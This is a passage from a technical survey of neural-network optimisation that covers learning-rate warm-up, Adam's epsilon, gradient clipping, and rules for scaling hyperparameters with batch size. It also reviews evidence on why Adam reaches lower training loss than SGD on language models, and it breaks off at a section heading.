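Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) provide the clearest tests of these explanations for Adam in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model for 5,000 steps. Without warm-up, AdamW made faster progress at first than with it, but then fell permanently behind. They traced the large early updates mainly to the bias correction of the first moment.

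They then replaced Adam's update with the sign of the averaged gradient, scaled so that the update's overall length followed the learning-rate schedule exactly. Warm-up still helped, but less. The remaining benefit cannot come from a noisy divisor, because this optimiser has no second moment, or from the overall length of the early updates, which the experiment controlled.

Kosson and colleagues found two other reasons why training needs warm-up. Weights start out small, so an update of a given length turns a neuron's weight vector through a larger angle early in training. The gradients of different examples also point in very similar directions at the start, so the network's internal representations change too fast. Scaling each neuron's update to the size of its weights, and adding either high momentum or a correction for how noisy the gradient is, greatly reduced or removed the need for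 warm-up.

These results do not rule out curvature as an explanation, but most of the evidence for it comes from SGD with momentum. Curvature is also harder to interpret in networks with normalisation layers, because shrinking the weights raises the curvature without changing the network's output.

Recent theory supports the curvature account for simpler optimisers. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) derives the benefit of warm-up from early curvature that falls with the loss. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) proves that, when curvature varies in a similar way, warm-up can speed up gradient descent by a factor proportional to the number of steps T, and SGD by a factor proportional to √T, compared with learning rates that never rise. The proofs do not cover momentum or Adam.

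Warm-up may matter less when training starts from good weights. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports experiments that adapted CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model, to new tasks from a few examples per class. Decaying the learning rate after warm-up mattered much more than the length of the warm-up. With a constant learning rate after warm-up, accuracy was 74.4% when warm-up took 5% of training and 74.7% when it took 20%. With cosine decay, accuracy was 76.3% in both cases. In the same paper, scaling Adam once so that its first step was as long as SGD's worked better than matching the length at every step.

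### ε as a hidden hyperparameter

Many users never change ε from its default, although it controls how strongly Adam rescales each parameter. Take two parameters whose √v̂ is 0.01 and 0.00001:

| ε | Ratio of their effective learning rates |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 999 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 92 |
| 1 | 1.01 |

When ε is much larger than every √v̂, the update is close to η m̂/ε, which is SGD with momentum. Adam with ε = 1 and η = 1 then behaves like SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and summed momentum of 0.9. In this regime, only the ratio η/ε affects the update, so a tenfold increase in ε requires a tenfold increase in η to keep the update about the same.

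Schmidt and colleagues treat Adam as two different optimisers, depending on whether only η is tuned or β1, β2 and ε are tuned as well. Tuning only η is easy but limits what Adam can do. Tuning all four lets Adam imitate SGD, so with a thorough enough search it should never do worse than SGD, but good settings are much harder to find.

A moderate ε can also replace warm-up, though less effectively. In the translation experiment, Liu and colleagues avoided the failure by raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, but the final loss was much worse than with warm-up. They suspect that such a large ε distorts the effective learning rates and slows training.

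### Gradient clipping

If clipping limits the gradient's length to c, an SGD step without momentum is never longer than ηc, where η is the learning rate. This protects SGD from a large early gradient. If the gradient exceeds the limit at nearly every step, nearly every step has length ηc. Multiplying the loss by a constant then no longer changes the best learning rate, which removes one of the main reasons SGD lacks a good default learning rate. Comparisons of how much tuning Adam and SGD need should therefore state whether SGD used clipping. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues used warm-up and a clipping limit of 1 for both optimisers.

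Clipping does not change Adam's first step unless ε is large relative to the clipped gradient. It multiplies every gradient by the same factor, which cancels between the first and second moments, so each parameter still moves by η. Clipping helps later, when one gradient is much larger than those already in the averages. Xu describes a more selective method, SPAM, which clips only rare spikes and periodically resets the momentum, because a single bad gradient can distort the averages long after it has passed.

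### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

Some training instabilities appear only in very large models, where repeated experiments are too expensive. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) showed that raising the learning rate reproduces two of them in small models. In one, the scores that determine how strongly each token attends to the others grow too large. In the other, the scores for the next word drift away from the log-probabilities they should represent. Remedies already used in large models worked equally well in the small ones. Combining such techniques let small models reach similar losses across learning rates that differed by orders of magnitude. Sensitivity to the learning rate therefore depends on the network's design as well as the optimiser.

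In 2026, Chen and colleagues used a high learning rate to provoke late failures in small models. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues include one of the remedies, QKNorm, in their standard Transformer recipe. QKNorm normalises the vectors that produce the attention scores. But a high learning rate does not reproduce every effect of scale. If the statistical explanation holds for some loss spikes, small models will show those spikes less often than large ones at any given learning rate.

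## How batch size changes the best hyperparameters

Hyperparameters that work well at one batch size often work badly at another. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but the same amount of data provides fewer steps, so each step has to make more progress. Scaling rules adjust the learning rate and other settings to compensate. They work only up to a certain batch size, because once the gradient has almost no noise left, a larger batch barely improves it.

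### The critical batch size

McCandlish and colleagues derived this limit for plain SGD. Let G be the gradient on all the data, H the Hessian and Σ/B the covariance of the gradient noise. For a small step, the loss changes on average by

−η|G|² + ½η² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is progress. The bracket is the cost of taking a step of finite length: GᵀHG comes from curvature along the gradient, and tr(HΣ)/B comes from noise that pushes the weights along steep directions. The best learning rate is

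η₀ / (1 + N/B), with N = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

where η₀ is the best rate without noise. The progress per step shrinks by the same factor, 1 + N/B. If the noise scale N is 1,000, a batch of 10 makes about 1% of the progress of a noise-free step and a batch of 20 makes about 2%, so doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. A batch of 10,000 makes 91% and a batch of 20,000 makes 95%, so doubling gains almost nothing.

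Over a whole run, this leads to a trade-off between steps and data. If C is the critical batch size, reaching a given loss takes 1 + C/B times the minimum number of steps and 1 + B/C times the minimum number of examples:

| Batch size | Steps, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| C/16 | 17 | 1.06 |
| C/8 | 9 | 1.13 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| 8C | 1.13 | 9 |
| 16C | 1.06 | 17 |

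McCandlish and colleagues trained networks at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate for each, and found that most results fitted this curve closely. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for a small autoencoder to about 15,000 images for an ImageNet classifier and more than 10 million game observations for agents playing Dota 2. A simplified noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², predicted the critical batch size to within roughly a factor of ten. The critical batch size also grew tenfold or more during training, because the full gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the noise stays about the same.

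*Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested the pattern on a much larger scale, with 168,160 models trained on 35 combinations of network, dataset and optimiser. The measure was the number of steps needed to reach a target error on held-out data. In every combination, larger batches first cut the steps in proportion, then gave diminishing returns, then none. The batch sizes at which these changes happened depended more on the network and optimiser than on the dataset. SGD with momentum could use much larger batches than plain SGD. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that Adam and K-FAC, a method that rescales gradients using estimates of curvature, have much larger critical batch sizes than SGD with momentum.

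### The linear rule for SGD

Suppose the gradient G hardly changes over k steps of SGD. The weights then move by kηG on average, and the random part of the movement has covariance kη²Σ/B. With a batch 16 times larger, the same data provides only k/16 steps. Multiplying η by 16 keeps both quantities the same:

average movement: (k/16)(16η)G = kηG
covariance: (k/16)(16η)² Σ/(16B) = kη²Σ/B

The linear scaling rule keeps the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, fixed. Keeping the random part of a single step fixed instead would make η grow only as √B. Hoffer and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2017. But if the batch size grows 16-fold, this rule raises η only 4-fold, so the weights would move only a quarter as far for the same data.

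The linear rule assumes that one long step can replace 16 short ones, an assumption that fails if the gradient changes much over those steps. Raising SGD's learning rate from 0.1 to 1.6 also lowers the stability threshold from a sharpness of 20 to 1.25, so training may become unstable. The rule also fails near the critical batch size. According to the formula of McCandlish and colleagues, a 16-fold increase in batch size from N/16 to N raises the best learning rate only 8.5-fold. Shallue and colleagues tuned the learning rate, momentum and schedule separately at every batch size and found that no simple rule, including the linear one, held on all problems or at all batch sizes.

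### The square-root rule for Adam

Adam needs a different rule because its divisor changes with the batch size. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) derives one from stochastic differential equations, which describe a path as a steady drift plus continuous random motion. If training at two batch sizes approximates the same equation, the weights should have nearly the same probability distribution after the same amount of data.

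A simplified case with RMSProp gives the main idea. Suppose a parameter's average gradient is a constant G, and the noise in each batch gradient has standard deviation s/√B, which is much larger than G. The divisor √v then settles near s/√B. After k steps, the parameter has moved by kηG√B/s on average, with variance kη². With 16 times the batch and k/16 steps, the variance stays the same only if η is four times larger. The average movement is then also unchanged:

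(k/16)(4η) G (4√B)/s = kηG√B/s

Under the square-root rule, Adam's learning rate η grows as the square root of the batch size. When the batch size grows 16-fold, η rises fourfold and the divisor √v falls fourfold, so the effective learning rate η/√v grows 16-fold. The square-root rule for η is therefore the linear rule applied to the effective learning rate.

The moments also have to average over the same amount of data as before. Since each step now uses 16 times as much, they must reach back a sixteenth as many steps, which means multiplying 1 − β1 and 1 − β2 by 16. Finally, ε must shrink fourfold to stay in proportion to √v. This is the full rule for a 16-fold increase in batch size, next to the linear rule for SGD:

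| Setting | Small batch | Batch 16 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for the same data | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| SGD, η | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Adam, η | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Adam, β2 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Adam, ε | 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Adam, β1 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

β1 can't be negative, so the rule as written works here only if β1 starts above 0.9375. Raising each beta to the 16th power gives almost the same result for values close to 1 and never produces a negative number. It again turns 0.999 into 0.984, but it turns 0.9 into 0.19, which leaves Adam with almost no momentum. Later experiments suggest leaving β1 unchanged.

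Malladi and colleagues proved that the rule approximately preserves training for smooth losses whose gradient noise has no extreme outliers. If the batch grows by a factor κ, the average of any well-behaved measurement, such as the loss, differs between the original and large-batch runs by at most a constant times (1 + κ)η², so the guarantee weakens as κ grows. In their experiments, two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 256 and 8,192 differed by at most 3 percentage points. In larger tests, the differences were at most 1.5 points of test accuracy for image models and 0.5 in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for language models.

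The rule holds only when the noise is much larger than the gradient. If the gradient is much larger than the noise, √v is close to |G| at any batch size, and every step has length of about η. A 16 times larger batch gives a sixteenth as many steps per epoch, so η must grow 16-fold to cover the same distance. Malladi and colleagues proved that in their simplified case no suitable stochastic differential equation exists when the noise is much smaller than the gradient.

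*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) also objects that a scaling rule can leave the differential equation unchanged and still alter the run, because the second moment, measured relative to the noise variance, starts from a different value. It recommends keeping a useful quantity fixed instead, such as the loss level at which training settles. For SGD this again gives the linear rule. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a family of rules for RMSProp and Adam, with the square-root rule at one end. At the other end is a rule that keeps the average gradient's contribution to the second moment, a contribution that disappears from the equation when noise dominates.

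### Training with one sequence per batch

Marek and colleagues tested these rules on language models with batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. They ran a grid search over the learning rate, β1 and β2 on the 30-million-parameter model mentioned earlier. Training that model took about 1.2 million steps at batch size 1 and fewer than 300 at 4,096.

With suitable settings, Adam trained stably at every batch size. The best β2 followed a simple rule, which is to keep the half-life of the second moment fixed in tokens:

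new β2 = old β2^(new batch size / old batch size)

When the batch size increases 16-fold, this again changes a β2 of 0.999 to 0.984. Reducing the batch size from 512 to 1 changes a β2 of 0.95 to 0.9999. The default β1 of 0.9 worked well at every batch size tested, contrary to the rule of Malladi and colleagues. The best learning rate also rose much more slowly than that rule predicts, by about 3-fold instead of 32-fold between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024. This is closer to the sixth root of the batch size than the square root.

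A fixed β2 may explain earlier reports that small batches work badly for language models. In an experiment by Lechao Xiao with β2 fixed at 0.95, batches of 16 and 32 did worse than batches of 128 and 256. Marek and colleagues reproduced this result, then adjusted β2 with the half-life rule and changed nothing else. The small batches then did as well as the larger ones.

Training with small batches was also less sensitive to hyperparameters. At batch size 1, Adam's loss stayed close to its lowest value across every learning rate, β1 and β2 in the search. At larger batch sizes, the loss rose sharply when any of these moved away from its best value. Marek and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the learning rate and β1 together on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Batch sizes 1 and 512 reached a similar best loss, but batch size 1 reached it over a much wider range of settings.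 They suspect this is because large-batch runs take fewer steps and so need larger ones, which move the weights further into regions where the current gradient is a poor guide.

They use the same idea to explain why SGD needs momentum at large batch sizes. Long steps overshoot in steep directions, and momentum cancels some of the resulting oscillation. Short steps don't overshoot, so there is little oscillation to cancel. They illustrate this on the loss x + 10y², which is much steeper in y. With ten long steps and little noise, momentum reduced the oscillation in y and sped up progress in x, but with a hundred short, noisy steps it made little difference.

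SGD without momentum came surprisingly close to Adam at batch size 1. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, SGD at batch size 1 matched AdamW at batch size 512. This comparison favoured SGD, because Marek and colleagues tried four learning rates for SGD but ran AdamW only with its standard settings. Adam at batch size 1, with untuned settings taken from the scaling rule, beat both. On the 124-million-parameter model, they tuned the learning rate of every optimiser, and SGD was slightly worse than AdamW.

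At batch sizes of 1 and 2, the chips did 30–70% less useful computation per second. Marek and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest batch that fully uses the hardware, which can be a few thousand tokens on one chip but many millions on a large cluster. They advise against gradient accumulation, in which a chip adds up gradients from several small batches before each update, unless several copies of the model train in parallel.

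### Raising the batch size during training

Large clusters need large batches, but the critical batch size limits how large a batch can usefully be. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly at different points in the training of OLMo language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They started several short runs from a saved checkpoint, each with a different batch size and a learning rate scaled by the square-root rule. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss after 2 billion tokens was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

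The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or nearly 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models were similar. The simplified noise scale of McCandlish and colleagues underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. Merrill and colleagues point out that the formula assumes SGD and equal curvature in all directions, neither of which holds for language models trained with Adam.

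Because the critical batch size starts small and grows, they proposed batch-size warm-up. They trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, starting with batches of 1,024 documents and doubling them after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. At each doubling, they multiplied the learning rate by √2. They then trained for another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. Two control runs used a fixed batch size throughout:

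| Run | Loss before final decay | Loss after final decay | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-size warm-up | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 43% |
| Fixed at 1,024 | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 0% |
| Fixed at 4,096 | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 75% |

Warm-up gave the lowest loss, but after the final decay the three runs' losses were within 0.0073 of each other, which is less than the tolerance of 0.01 used to find the critical batch size. The run with a fixed batch of 4,096 had a loss only 0.002 higher than the small-batch run and took a quarter of the steps. Warm-up also did slightly worse than the small-batch run on a set of question-answering tasks, at 1.0076 bits per byte against 0.9999. The experiment shows that a language model can train in far fewer steps with almost no increase in loss, but it doesn't show that warm-up is meaningfully better than a large fixed batch.

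### Testing hundreds of scaling rules

Different derivations can give different scaling rules for the same optimiser. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, show this for the common setup where Muon updates the weight matrices and AdamW updates everything else. Matching a stochastic differential equation gives linear scaling for Muon's learning rate, while minimising an upper bound on the optimisation error gives square-root scaling.

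They compared both rules with a grid of alternatives. Each learning rate and weight decay could stay fixed, grow as the square root of the batch size, or grow in proportion to it. Muon's momentum, β1 and β2 could each stay fixed or shrink so that its moving average covered the same amount of data. This gave 216 rules for language modelling and 648 for CIFAR-5M, an image dataset large enough to train on in a single pass, where they scaled the two weight decays separately. They tuned the settings at a small batch size, 128,000 tokens or 256 images, then applied every rule at several larger batch sizes.

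The best rule for language modelling kept both learning rates fixed and raised Muon's weight decay in proportion to the batch size, whereas the best rule on CIFAR-5M kept weight decay fixed and raised both learning rates in proportion to the square root of the batch size. The best learning-rate scaling for language modelling also changed with batch size, from square-root scaling at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens to fixed learning rates at 1 and 2 million. At those two largest sizes, both theoretical rules did worse than leaving every setting unchanged.

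Raising weight decay makes sense for the same reason as lowering β2. Weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is the decay coefficient, so the influence of an old update fades over about 1/(ηλ) steps. With 16 times fewer steps, λ must be 16 times larger for old updates to fade over the same amount of data.

The best rules in both settings kept β1 and Muon's momentum fixed. In language modelling, the best rule also adjusted β2 as Marek and colleagues recommend. Any rule for the learning rate is best treated as a starting point for further tuning.

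### Why one exponent cannot fit every direction

Dang and colleagues explain the failure of fixed rules with the noisy quadratic model, in which each direction i has its own curvature hᵢ and its own gradient noise cᵢ. If wᵢ is the distance from the minimum, the batch gradient in that direction is

hᵢwᵢ + √(cᵢ/B) z

where z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The optimiser in their analysis moves each parameter by η in the direction opposite to the sign of the averaged gradient, which is what Muon does when the weight is a single number. Without momentum, the average step towards the minimum is

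η erf( hᵢwᵢ √(B/(2cᵢ)) )

where erf, the error function, rises in proportion to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. When noise dominates, the sign is nearly a coin toss, so the average step is tiny but grows with √B. When the gradient dominates, the sign is almost always right, and a larger batch cannot improve it.

To cover the same distance with the same data, the learning rate has to make up for whatever the larger batch does not. For a 16-fold increase, three directions with different ratios of gradient to noise need quite different learning rates:

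| Gradient ÷ noise at the small batch | Average step, small batch | Average step, batch 16 times larger | Increase in η needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008η | 0.032η | 4-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.38η | 0.95η | 6.4-fold |
| 3 | 0.997η | η | 16-fold |

The best η grows with the square root of the batch size in the noisiest direction and almost linearly in the clearest. A real network has directions of all three kinds, but the optimiser has only one η for each parameter group. When Dang and colleagues tuned η separately for single directions, the best scaling shifted from roughly square-root towards linear as the squared curvature grew relative to the noise.

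They then looked for the same effect in a language model. They took checkpoints from a run with batches of 128,000 tokens and continued training for another 134 million tokens, about 8% of the total. Switching to batches 16 times larger, with a learning rate four times higher, gave a higher loss than keeping the small batch. In a third continuation, the weights still received small-batch updates along the 768 sharpest of roughly 85 million directions, and large-batch updates along the rest. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss for checkpoints from steps 1,000 to 9,000. Doing the same for 768 random directions changed the extra loss by at most 3%.

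The size of the effect fits the model. Where the gradient dominates, 16 small-batch steps of length η move the weights four times as far as one large-batch step of length 4η. But small-batch updates also let the optimiser adjust its direction 16 times as often, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Dang and colleagues chose the directions by curvature and did not measure noise. The benefit disappeared for checkpoints from steps 11,000 and 12,000, when the learning rate was already falling. The test also covers only the period shortly after a switch, so it gives little evidence about the final loss of a full run.

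### Optimiser rankings change with batch size

The same model explains why the best optimiser can depend on the batch size, even when every optimiser is well tuned. Dang and colleagues compared SGD with Newton's method, which divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature. If one direction is sharp and noise-free and another is flat and noisy, Newton's method reduces the error equally fast in both, but dividing by the small curvature magnifies the noise in the flat direction. SGD makes fast progress in the sharp direction and barely moves in the flat one, so it picks up little noise.

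Dang and colleagues proved that for any sufficiently large amount of data, there is a two-direction problem on which tuned SGD does better than tuned Newton's method at batch size 1, but worse when a single batch contains all the data. The result still holds when both methods use tuned momentum. With a batch size of 1 there are many noisy steps, and avoiding noise can matter more than speed. With one full batch there is only one step, which Newton's method can use to go almost straight to the minimum in both directions, but no single learning rate lets SGD do the same.

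Dang and colleagues found similar reversals in language models. They trained with five optimisers, Adam, Lion, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, on about 1.7 billion tokens and tuned each one separately at every batch size. Shampoo rescales whole weight matrices instead of single parameters, and SOAP combines that approach with Adam. SOAP had the lowest validation loss from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, by up to 0.012. At 2 million tokens, Shampoo had the lowest loss and SOAP was third, 0.021 behind. Muon's loss was 0.0035 lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens and 0.0037 higher at 2 million. The differences between Muon and Shampoo are small, but the change from SOAP to Shampoo as the best optimiser also occurred when they replaced weight decay with a method that holds the size of each weight matrix constant.

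An earlier study by Vyas and colleagues found the opposite trend. SOAP's advantage over Shampoo grew as the batch size increased from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The two studies used different models and different versions of SOAP, and nobody has established which difference reversed the trend.

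## Why Adam reaches lower training loss than SGD, and when it does not

On language models, SGD usually ends training with a much higher loss than Adam. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text and reached a final validation loss of 2.21 with Adam and 3.48 with SGD. A loss of 2.21 corresponds to choosing between about 9 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.48 to about 32.

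The gap in training loss between Adam and SGD varies a great deal with the set-up, and on some tasks SGD reaches the lower loss. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model on a billion tokens, tuned SGD's momentum as well as its learning rate, and clipped the gradients. Adam reached a training loss of 3.68 and SGD reached 4.00.

Researchers have proposed several causes. If the gap persists without a proposed cause, that cause is not necessary, and if the cause is present without the gap, it is not sufficient. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues provide the widest set of such tests, on four kinds of data:

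| Data | Classes to predict | Transformer | Other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, web text | 50,257 tokens, very uneven | GPT | Gated convolutions |
| ImageNet-21K, photographs | 19,167 classes, very uneven | Vision Transformer | ResNet50 |
| HG38, the human genome | 5 symbols, nearly even | GPT | Linear-attention model |
| ZINC250K, molecules | None (predicts a number) | Graph Transformer | Graph attention network |

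The learning rate and momentum of both optimisers were tuned at every batch size. For Adam, β1 was set equal to β2, so that each optimiser had two settings to tune.

### Heavy-tailed gradient noise

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, measured how far batch gradients fell from the full gradient in two networks. In ResNet50, an image classifier on which SGD beats Adam, the distances clustered around their mean. In BERT, a Transformer language model on which Adam beats SGD, the distances were heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values were much more common than under a bell curve. Some were far larger than the mean, and the estimated variance had still not settled after nearly 10 million samples.

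Such noise can break SGD. On the parabola ½x² with random error ξ in the gradient, a step gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − η) xₜ − ηξₜ

so the average of x² is at least η² times the average of ξ². If the noise has infinite variance, the average squared gradient is infinite after a single step, however small η is. Clipping prevents this. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that clipped SGD converges under heavy-tailed noise, at the best rate any algorithm can guarantee. The theorem about unclipped SGD is weaker than it looks, because rare, enormous jumps make the average infinite while x usually stays moderate.

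Their experiments suggested that robustness to outliers did not fully explain Adam's advantage over SGD. Clipping the gradient's overall length sped up SGD but left it far behind Adam. Clipping each parameter's gradient separately, with a threshold based on the size of its recent gradients, beat Adam on a 12-layer BERT, with a validation loss of 1.615 compared with Adam's 1.718.

If gradient noise causes the gap in training loss between Adam and SGD, larger batches should shrink it. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* on two image tasks and three language tasks, raising the batch size in steps up to the entire dataset and tuning the learning rate each time. On the language tasks, the gap grew. Beyond a certain batch size, further increases barely changed how fast SGD's loss fell per step, but they made Adam's loss fall faster.

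Kunstner et al. (2023) also tested sign descent, which moves every parameter by the learning rate η against the sign of its gradient. With small batches, it could be worse than SGD. With full batches and momentum, it closed most of the gap in training loss between SGD and Adam, and sometimes beat Adam. Dividing the whole gradient by its length, which leaves the relative sizes of the parameters' steps unchanged, helped less. Much of Adam's advantage therefore comes from changing those relative sizes.

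The models were small and trained for few steps at a constant learning rate, so the full-batch runs may show only the start of training. Momentum was fixed at 0.9. The full-batch runs still show that a gap between Adam and SGD can exist without sampling noise.

### Rare words

Another explanation is that some words are much rarer than others. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) summarises 2024 work by Kunstner and others, who found that SGD lowers the loss on rare words much more slowly than on common ones, while Adam makes steady progress on both. A gap between the two optimisers also appeared on image data with uneven classes and vanished when the classes were balanced.

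The output layer shows why this could happen. It has one row of weights per word, and each occurrence of a word in the training text pulls that word's row towards the network's current internal representation. With a large batch, the total pull is proportional to the word's frequency. If one word makes up 1% of the text and another 0.001%, SGD pulls the common word's row about 1,000 times as hard. Adam divides out the size of each pull, so both rows can move by about η per step. A learning rate 1,000 times higher would help SGD with the rare word but could make the common word's row unstable.

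Simplified models support this mechanism. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues cite a proof that the advantage of adaptive methods over full-batch gradient descent grows with vocabulary size when a linear model predicts each word from the previous one. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) isolates the effect of uneven word frequencies in a model that keeps the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities and makes each word's probability depend on the scores of all the words.

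Adam can reach a lower loss than SGD even without uneven class frequencies. The genome data has five symbols, four of them almost equally common and the fifth marking unsequenced positions. At a batch size of 256, SGD's final loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's. The gap persisted when the nucleotides were grouped into fours or sixes, which gave larger, uneven vocabularies. On the molecule data, where the network predicts a number instead of a class, SGD's loss was about 20% higher.

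Having many unevenly represented classes does not guarantee that Adam will reach a lower loss than SGD, either. ImageNet-21K has thousands of such classes, yet at a batch size of 256 SGD trained a vision Transformer to a loss about 12% lower than Adam's. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues also repeated the 2024 experiment on an uneven subset of ImageNet, in which the k-th class has about 1,300/k images. With the original network, SGD's final loss was 0.183 higher than Adam's. With a modernised network and gradient clipping, it was only 0.012 higher, and SGD had the lower loss for most of the run. They changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show which change mattered.

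The gap between Adam and SGD also depends on batch size. Srećković and colleagues sorted tokens into ten groups by frequency. With 1,024 sequences per batch, SGD was behind Adam in every group, and furthest behind on rare tokens. With 64 sequences, SGD was no longer further behind on rare tokens than on common ones, although token frequencies were just as uneven.

### Parts of the network with different curvature

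Yushun Zhang and others proposed in 2024 that SGD struggles because the curvature of a Transformer's loss differs greatly between blocks of parameters. Srećković and colleagues illustrate the idea with two quadratic losses of nine parameters. Both have the same nine curvatures, which are 1, 2, 3, 99, 100, 101, 4,998, 4,999 and 5,000, but arranged differently:

- In the uneven version, one block of three parameters has curvatures 1 to 3, another 99 to 101, and another 4,998 to 5,000.
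- In the even version, every block contains one small, one medium and one large curvature.

Full-batch gradient descent is equally slow on both versions. Its learning rate must stay below 2/5,000, or 0.0004, so each step closes less than 0.04% of the remaining distance along the direction with curvature 1. In the uneven version, Adam can give the flattest block a much higher effective learning rate. It can do little in the even version, because the curvatures are mixed within each block and nearly every parameter affects a steep direction.

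The gap between Adam and SGD was larger in the uneven version, as the proposal predicts. But Adam improved with batch size in both versions, while SGD did not seem to improve in either. Differences between blocks therefore widen the gap, but Adam can gain from large batches without them.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues looked for the responsible parts of a real language model. They trained some layers of the 50-million-parameter GPT with Adam and the rest with SGD, using 1,024 sequences of 256 tokens per batch:

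| Layers trained with Adam | Training loss | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.995 | 0% |
| Normalisation | 3.962 | 11% |
| Embedding (input) | 3.891 | 33% |
| Output | 3.780 | 69% |
| Normalisation and output | 3.737 | 83% |
| All three | 3.719 | 88% |
| Every layer | 3.683 | 100% |

The large effect of the output layer fits the curvature explanation, but it fits the rare-word explanation equally well, because that layer has a separate row for every word.

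Adam can reach lower training loss than SGD even in a model without attention, the operation that lets a Transformer combine information from different positions. When Zhang, Islamov and colleagues replaced attention with gated convolutions, SGD's loss was about 10% above Adam's, compared with 8% for the GPT, which uses attention.

Other design choices can reverse the ranking. Starting from ResNet50, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues added three features of ConvNeXt, a later convolutional network, one after another. Each network trained on ImageNet-21K for one epoch:

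| Network | Adam loss | SGD loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.133 | 5.337 |
| + layer normalisation | 7.725 | 7.162 |
| + GELU activation | 6.275 | 6.306 |
| + depthwise convolution | 6.071 | 6.791 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 |

Adam overtook SGD only when the changes were combined, mainly because they made SGD worse. Adam's loss fell from 6.133 to 6.071, while SGD's rose from 5.337 to 6.791. The original ResNet50 trained with SGD still had the lowest loss in the table.

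The vision Transformer on which SGD beat Adam also has embedding, attention and output layers, so combining these layers does not guarantee an advantage for Adam. This is weaker evidence against the curvature explanation than it first appears, because it is based on the network's design and not on measured curvatures.

### Small batches nearly close the gap

Srećković and colleagues looked for conditions under which SGD works on language models. They trained a 160-million-parameter Transformer on 1.3 billion tokens in sequences of 512, clipped the gradients, and tuned the learning rate and momentum:

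| Sequences per batch | Approximate steps | Adam perplexity | SGD perplexity | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 40,000 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 0.07 |
| 256 | 10,000 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 2,500 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 0.81 |

With 64 sequences per batch, SGD did almost as well as Adam. With smaller batches and long runs, SGD outperformed Adam, including on a 410-million-parameter model with 8 sequences per batch and a 1-billion-parameter model with 16. Small-batch SGD performed equally well without gradient clipping, but large-batch SGD diverged without it.

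SGD beat Adam partly because Srećković and colleagues kept Adam's β2 at 0.95, which is too low for tiny batches. When Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tuned β1 and β2 separately for their GPT, Adam roughly matched SGD at a batch size of 16 with β2 = 0.999, and at a batch size of 1 with β2 = 0.9999. They interpret this as Adam turning into SGD, since its divisors hardly change when β2 is so high, although each parameter can still keep its own divisor.

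These results contradict the noise explanation, because the noisiest batches gave the smallest gap. They also indicate that slow progress is a problem for large-batch SGD. At a fixed batch size, the gap narrowed as Srećković and colleagues trained for more steps.

This happens because, while noise dominates, a larger batch lengthens the average step of a sign-based optimiser, as in the noisy quadratic model above, whereas SGD can benefit only by raising its learning rate. The linear scaling rule would increase that rate from 0.5 at a batch size of 64 sequences to 8 at 1,024, but in these experiments the best rate at 1,024 was still 0.5, and higher rates could be unstable.

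### What limits SGD's learning rate

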